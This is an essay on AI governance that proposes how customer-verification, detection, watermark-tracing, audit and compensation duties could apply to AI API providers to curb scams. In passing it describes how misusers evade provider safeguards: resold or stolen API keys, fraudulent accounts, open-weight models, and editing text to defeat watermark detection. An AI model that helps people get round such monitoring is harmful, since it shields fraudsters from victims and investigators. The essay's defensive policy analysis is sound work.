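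People who want AI providers to monitor their customers mostly argue by analogy with banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power check their customers' identities, as banks do. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) takes as one model the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, under which American banks keep customer records and report certain transactions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI models in use and draws lessons from the monitoring of financial transactions, drug side effects and aviation safety. The comparison with banks fits well in one respect, because a bank's customer, like an AI provider's, may be a criminal whose victim is not a customer. But a request for a friendly note about the stock market lacks the amount and recipient that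 a bank transfer has.

Platform law is awkward to extend to AI APIs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act both assume a platform that makes other people's content available. It cites an argument by Hacker, Engel and Mauer that a user who prompts a platform's AI tool produces the content jointly with the platform, so the Digital Services Act doesn't cover that content. If they are right about social networks, the argument applies at least as strongly to APIs. Legislators would have to define the new duties by what an AI provider sells.

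### Risk assessment and codes

Platforms can easily write poor risk assessments, as the early British ones showed. The duty to assess risks still gave the European Commission a case against Meta that didn't depend on proving any single advertisement illegal. Under a similar duty, an AI provider would have to assess how scammers use its models, for example for translation or through resold accounts. Deployers with public products would write a shorter assessment.

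A company assessing itself from its own logs would miss the scams it had failed to recognise. AI providers' voluntary safety frameworks have a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's promise of identity checks for customers with "high output needs", and scores that provider's framework at 0% for proof that its containment measures are sufficient. A law could require providers to include outside evidence in their assessments, such as tips from banks and messaging services, and to test their models with mock scams, as Ofcom proposes for tools that write advertisements.

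Codes of practice with a safe harbour have a mixed record, since Britain's current code lets a platform comply without searching for fraud. An API code might ask providers and deployers to attach an anonymous identifier to each end user's requests and to keep records of flagged accounts for a set time. But a safe harbour attracts only companies that would otherwise risk penalties, and AI providers currently face little liability for their customers' scams. Codes also change slowly. Ofcom may need nearly five years to settle whether platforms should search for fraud automatically, while AI providers replace their models several times in that period. Australia's approach, in which the code is only a minimum, would suit AI better.

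### Verifying API customers

Taiwan got Meta to verify every advertiser by threatening it with fines larger than its profits there. In Meta's tests, such rules cut scam advertisements by up to 29%, though many of the advertisements moved to other countries. Under a similar rule for an API, the provider would verify each deployer, and the deployer might have to verify its own users.

The second check is the expensive one. A vendor quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, according to Carrier Management. A deployer that spends thousands of dollars a month on an API would hardly notice that. But the scammer who wrote to the widow in Leeds paid $30 a month for his writing assistant. Checking him at that price would have used up two-thirds of his first payment, and the company would have had to check all its honest subscribers too. Lawmakers would be tempted to require checks only on deployers,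 which would leave the scammer unchecked.

Anthropic's 2026 privacy policy lets it ask for a passport or driving licence and a selfie, but Techzine reports that the revised policy doesn't apply to business customers, including those who use the API. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesman said the checks affect a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and give them a way to appeal. This seems a good use of verification. Showing a passport is a much smaller burden on an honest user than losing an account, so a provider can ask for one on fairly weak evidence.

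Customers who want Claude for security work face a much stricter check. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's ordinary models block most such work because the same skills can find a weakness and exploit it. To have the blocks eased, an organisation describes its work, commits to security controls and normally lets Anthropic keep its data to watch for misuse. Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, says the company reviews organisations for the highest tier together with the US government. Anthropic is also making customers with "Defense Access" give up API keys by 15 December 2026, and until then their keys expire every seven days. A seven-day limit would have shortened the three weeks for which hackers used one company's stolen key.

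Under the programme's rules on deployers, a security firm may apply to use the model on its clients' behalf, but only if its own staff operate it and the clients receive finished work. Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that clients operate themselves. Excluding such products is possible for security work but would be difficult for the ordinary API, which exists so that other companies can build products on it.

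Scammers also have more ways around an AI provider than around Facebook. Facebook can cut scammers off from its users, but an AI provider can only deny them a writing tool, which they can replace. *KYC in the LLM Era*, an article by Didit, a company that sells identity checks, cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese AI laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those laboratories had more money than most scammers, but resellers now offer similar access to anyone, and open-weight models require no account. Verification would therefore probably reduce AI-assisted scams by less than it reduced scam advertisements. Larger fines wouldn't help much, because a fine on a provider doesn't affect people who have already downloaded someone else's model.

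Opponents also think the checks would do harm. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) discusses the recent attacks on seven South Korean financial firms, in which a hacker stole data on about 68,000 people. He combined ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool, with commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Code. The security company CrowdStrike traced him through folders he had left open on the internet, and Avis argues that an identity register would have done no better. One careless hacker is weak evidence, since a register would matter most against people who hide their files. But the case does show how a user who lost access to commercial models could carry on with an open-source tool.

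Geudens argues in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* that compulsory checks create stores of personal data for thieves. The main example is a theft of data on about 1.2 million people in Flanders, but that data came from a supplier to recycling centres and had nothing to do with checking customers. The general point is still sound, and it matters here because criminals use stolen documents to pass identity checks. There may also be diplomatic objections. Lawfare noted that the proposed American rule for cloud companies could worry allies as well as adversaries, over privacy and their dependence on American technology.

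Identity checks work best where honest users are few and easy to recognise. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for people who use AI in biology, so that misuse can be traced. Scam messages can look like ordinary polite messages to strangers, and nobody could vouch for everyone who writes those. For scams, it seems sensible to check all deployers but ask end users for identification only after a warning sign. These checks would mostly help investigators after a scam is discovered, and would make a banned scammer find a new identity before returning.

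### Detection when the requests are identical

Meta's team for Chinese advertising showed that a company can find far more scams when it tries. Scam filters also affect honest customers, and nobody outside the companies knows how many. With an API, the provider would do most of the searching for misuse because it has the text and the specialists. The deployer would contribute information that only it can see, such as a user's payment card.

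Suppose a bank's training department asks a model for fifty text messages that imitate a courier company and demand a small fee, so that staff can learn to spot them. A fraudster asks for the same fifty. If nine in ten accounts making this request belong to trainers, the chance that the next one belongs to a fraudster is 10%. A better classifier can't change that, because it would only detect the request more reliably.

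Later requests are more useful evidence because a training department doesn't paste in a worried reply from a pensioner or ask how to reassure someone whose bank has just called. This is a reason to judge each user's requests over several weeks, which requires storing their text and giving each end user an identifier.

Verification can help by separating out the honest customers. Imagine that 1,000 accounts ask for fake courier messages in a month, 900 belonging to honest trainers and 100 to fraudsters. If missing a fraudster does four times as much harm as refusing an honest customer, the provider should refuse once the probability of fraud exceeds 20%. At 10%, it should serve everyone. But if 600 of the trainers prove where they work, 100 of the remaining 400 accounts, or 25%, are fraudulent, and the provider should refuse those 400 until they verify too. Anthropic's programme for security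 work applies similar reasoning. Verification makes sense for requests that few people have honest reasons to make, but not for requests such as a cheerful summary of share prices.

Some proposals would allow searches without keeping everyone's text. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that cloud companies could retain and inspect logs only when a high-precision signal points to particular kinds of misuse. For scams, few such signals exist beyond matches with known links and wallets. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring. Eligible organisations will be able to store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. This could suit a hospital well, but a scam centre posing as a business would control the evidence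 of its own misuse, so much will depend on which organisations Anthropic accepts. In the United States, the constitutional problem with compelled searches would remain.

### Can anyone trace scam text to a model?

Platforms respond better to trusted flaggers than to ordinary users, but there are too few flaggers for the number of scam advertisements. For an API, the flaggers would be organisations that receive victims' messages, such as banks and messaging services. The provider would search for the account that produced the text and, if the account belonged to a deployer, ask the deployer which user was responsible. OpenAI has already found scammers through tips from Meta and WhatsApp. But those who hold the messages usually don't know which company's model generated them.

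A watermark could show whether a provider's model wrote a passage. As the model writes, it is slightly more likely to choose certain words according to a hidden pattern, and a detector tests whether a passage follows that pattern more often than expected by chance. Providers are adding watermarks because the EU's AI Act requires them to make AI text identifiable by machine. Anthropic marks text from models launched since August 2026 wherever it offers them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), including through the API (InfoQ, 2026). OpenAI lets its API customers choose, and a deployer working for scammers has no reason to switch the watermark on.

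The watermark is harder to detect in short or edited text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector finds it in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of 300-word ones, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. A scammer's messages might be only 30 words long, but a bank with the victim's whole chat could join twenty of them, which should in principle give the detector enough text if the scammer pasted them unchanged.

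False alarms matter less for tracing than for screening the public, because the messages are already known to be part of a scam. If a bank submitted 1,000 long scam messages, of which 100 carried OpenAI's watermark, the detector would correctly match about 80 and wrongly match about nine. If the scammers had changed a quarter of the words and the 17% rate applied, it would correctly match 17 and still wrongly match about nine. A wrong match only makes the provider search its logs needlessly. A match would be riskier as evidence in court, since Claude's watermark can appear on a letter that a person wrote and Claude only proofread. Information Age adds that a missing watermark doesn't prove that a human wrote the text.

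Banks can't do this routinely yet. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and OpenAI gives its detector only to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case. Neither that detector nor Claude's watermark identifies the user, so the provider still has to find the account in its logs, which it may have deleted. It could instead keep coded fingerprints of short runs of words from each reply, so that a lightly edited message would still match in places. Fingerprints reveal much less than stored text, but anyone who held them could check whether a particular customer had received a particular sentence.

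### An audit in place of an archive

Public ad archives let consumer groups and fact-checkers find scams that no victim had reported, until Meta learned which searches regulators ran. AI API providers could not publish a similar archive of customers' prompts, which include medical histories and business secrets, so an independent auditor would have to examine their monitoring instead.

Auditors could test how well a provider detects scams by opening ordinary accounts, some through resellers and deployers, and running mock scams for several weeks, much as Jeff Horwitz placed fake advertisements on Facebook. If the provider stopped 60 of 200 mock scams, its detection rate would be about 30%, give or take six percentage points. Reading a random sample of conversations wouldn't work, because if 1 conversation in 100,000 is part of a scam, a sample of 10,000 will most likely contain none. Auditors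 could also review a random sample of 400 banned accounts to estimate the share banned by mistake. If that share was 10%, the margin of error would be about three points. Both tests are small enough to repeat every year.

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body to write audit rules for AI companies, with company staff on its technical committees. The body would bring in expertise and pay market wages. The paper acknowledges the danger that the industry would control the body, but argues that technology companies already influence policy out of public view. In tests that use mock scams, companies that knew the auditors' scripts or payment cards could do what Meta did with its archive. Company staff could reasonably help decide what to measure, but they should not know when or how the tests will happen.

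### Sharing what providers find

Singapore's police and Meta exchange information about scam accounts, but their counts differ, which makes the results hard to judge. AI providers arguably need to share more than platforms do because, as De Mello Barreto notes, a banned user can move to another company's model. A provider could pass scam links, wallet addresses and app names to its competitors, social networks and banks, as Anthropic did after finding the dating apps.

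Sharing the names of banned customers is riskier than sharing links. A small firm that one provider wrongly bans can now go to another, but if all providers used the same list, one mistake would shut the firm out of all of them.

The Bank Secrecy Act offers a legal model for keeping records that the police can obtain later. The US Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transactions and gave the government no direct access without legal process. However, people reveal far more to chatbots than to banks, and in 2018 the court gave phone location data stronger protection than it had given older kinds of business records. De Mello Barreto therefore suggests that software might scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, and that the law could forbid the police to use the data for anything else. A system with those limits couldn't be used against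 ordinary fraud, so anyone who wants AI providers to have scam duties has to argue for relaxing the limits. Privacy groups could fairly object that monitoring might then expand to other crimes.

### Compensation

British banks can refund scam victims under a simple rule because every authorised transfer passes through a bank that knows it handled the money. Nothing comparable connects a victim to an AI model. A victim would have to show whose model wrote the scammer's messages and that she wouldn't have paid without them. Australia's proposal to split liability equally would be even cruder for AI providers, because a provider might have done no more than translate a few messages.

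A narrower rule, like the EU's for platforms, might work. The provider would owe compensation only if it had received a specific report, could have identified the account, and had left it open, and only for losses the account caused afterwards. If a deployer refused to name the user, the deployer would pay. Few cases would meet these conditions, but the rule would give companies a reason to answer banks quickly. Like Europe's hosting rules, it would also discourage them from looking for scams, so it would need to accompany an audit.

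### What a provider gains and loses

Meta earns money from each scam advertisement, which helps to explain why it bans an advertiser only when it is 95% sure of fraud. An AI provider earns very little from a scam operation, even a large one. If each of the 200 texts for the widow in Leeds used 1,000 tokens (word fragments, the units providers bill by) at $10 per million, the provider earned $2 from a scam that cost her £40,000. At an assumed price of one cent a message, the provider would have earned about $24,000 from the studio for the 2.36 million messages that Claude wrote for the dating apps.

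The provider therefore has no commercial reason to protect scammers, but it also loses little by missing them. If an account has a 1% chance of belonging to a scammer and a five-minute review costs £2, the review is worthwhile only if a missed scam would cost the provider itself more than £200. At present the widow's loss costs the provider nothing unless it leads to a lawsuit or bad publicity. If the provider bore even 1% of her loss (£400), the review would be worthwhile.

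Providers do more than this calculation predicts, probably because they worry about their reputations and about regulation. They are likely to be more cautious about acting against deployers, because closing the account of a deployer with 50,000 users cuts off all of those users and loses a valuable customer. Meta had some of the same reasons to be patient with its Chinese advertising agencies.

A fine on an AI provider would not need to exceed its profits, as a fine in Taiwan did, because the provider earns hardly any revenue from scams. But it also earns little from any one honest user, so if the law punished only missed scams, the cheapest response would be to ban anyone who looked suspicious. Regulators would therefore have to count wrongful bans as well.

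### Frequent fraud and rare disasters

Fraud is common enough that a company can learn from its mistakes by testing a filter on thousands of past cases, adjusting the threshold and counting appeals. The law can also allow for some failures, as Britain's does, but few governments would accept a failure that let an attack shut down a country's hospitals.

The cost rule gives a much lower threshold for such attacks. If refusing an honest customer costs $1,000 and missing an attacker costs $1 billion, the provider should refuse anyone with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker. Nearly everyone it refuses at that threshold will be innocent. That is a good reason to block dangerous abilities by default and open them to verified customers, as Anthropic does for security work. Verification then mainly protects honest users from a very sensitive filter.

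Blocking by default requires filters that recognise dangerous requests, and those filters are still weak. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for the general release of its most capable security models. Ansari finds that commercial providers already have the technical basis for fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, but that these work only with a cooperative deployer and users of low or medium skill. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The mechanisms could therefore work against many scammers, unless they run their own apps or buy from resellers, but not against the best-equipped hackers.

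Reports and information sharing should work fairly well for ordinary hacking, which falls between fraud and catastrophe, because it is now frequent and companies that investigate break-ins collect evidence they can send to AI providers. Cloud companies might also notice unusually heavy computing by someone searching software for weaknesses, though *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests that such searches may not always stand out. A scammer's short messages would use too little computing to be noticed this way.

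For the rarest and worst attacks, reporting duties take effect only after the harm. Compensation duties would also fail, because the losses could exceed what the company owns, and liability beyond that point gives it little reason to spend more on prevention. Duties to assess risks, test models and verify customers are more useful because companies can carry them out before an attack.

| Duty | Version for an API | Who carries it out | Main obstacle | Suits scams? | Suits severe misuse? |
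|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Study and test how customers misuse the model | Provider, and deployers with public products | Companies can't see what they miss | Yes | Yes |
| Code with safe harbour | Minimum measures, such as a code for each end user | Provider and deployer | Little liability to escape, slow updates | Partly | Partly |
| Customer verification | Check deployers, and end users after a warning sign | Provider and deployer | Resellers, stolen keys, open-weight models | Partly | Yes, before giving access to risky abilities |
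| Proactive detection | Judge a user's requests over weeks | Provider, with the deployer's account data | Honest and criminal requests look the same | Partly | Yes, with blocking by default |
| Trusted flaggers | Banks and messaging services send in scam text | Provider, then deployer | Unreliable watermarks, deleted logs | Yes, if logs last | Only after an attack |
| Public archive | Mock scams and a sample of bans | Independent auditor | Companies may learn to recognise the tests | Yes, as an audit | Yes, with mock attacks |
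| Information sharing | Exchange links, wallets and app names | Provider | Privacy, and mistakes that spread | Yes, without names | Yes |
| Compensation | Pay for losses after ignoring a report | Provider, or a deployer that won't name the user | Proving which model wrote the text | Rarely | No |
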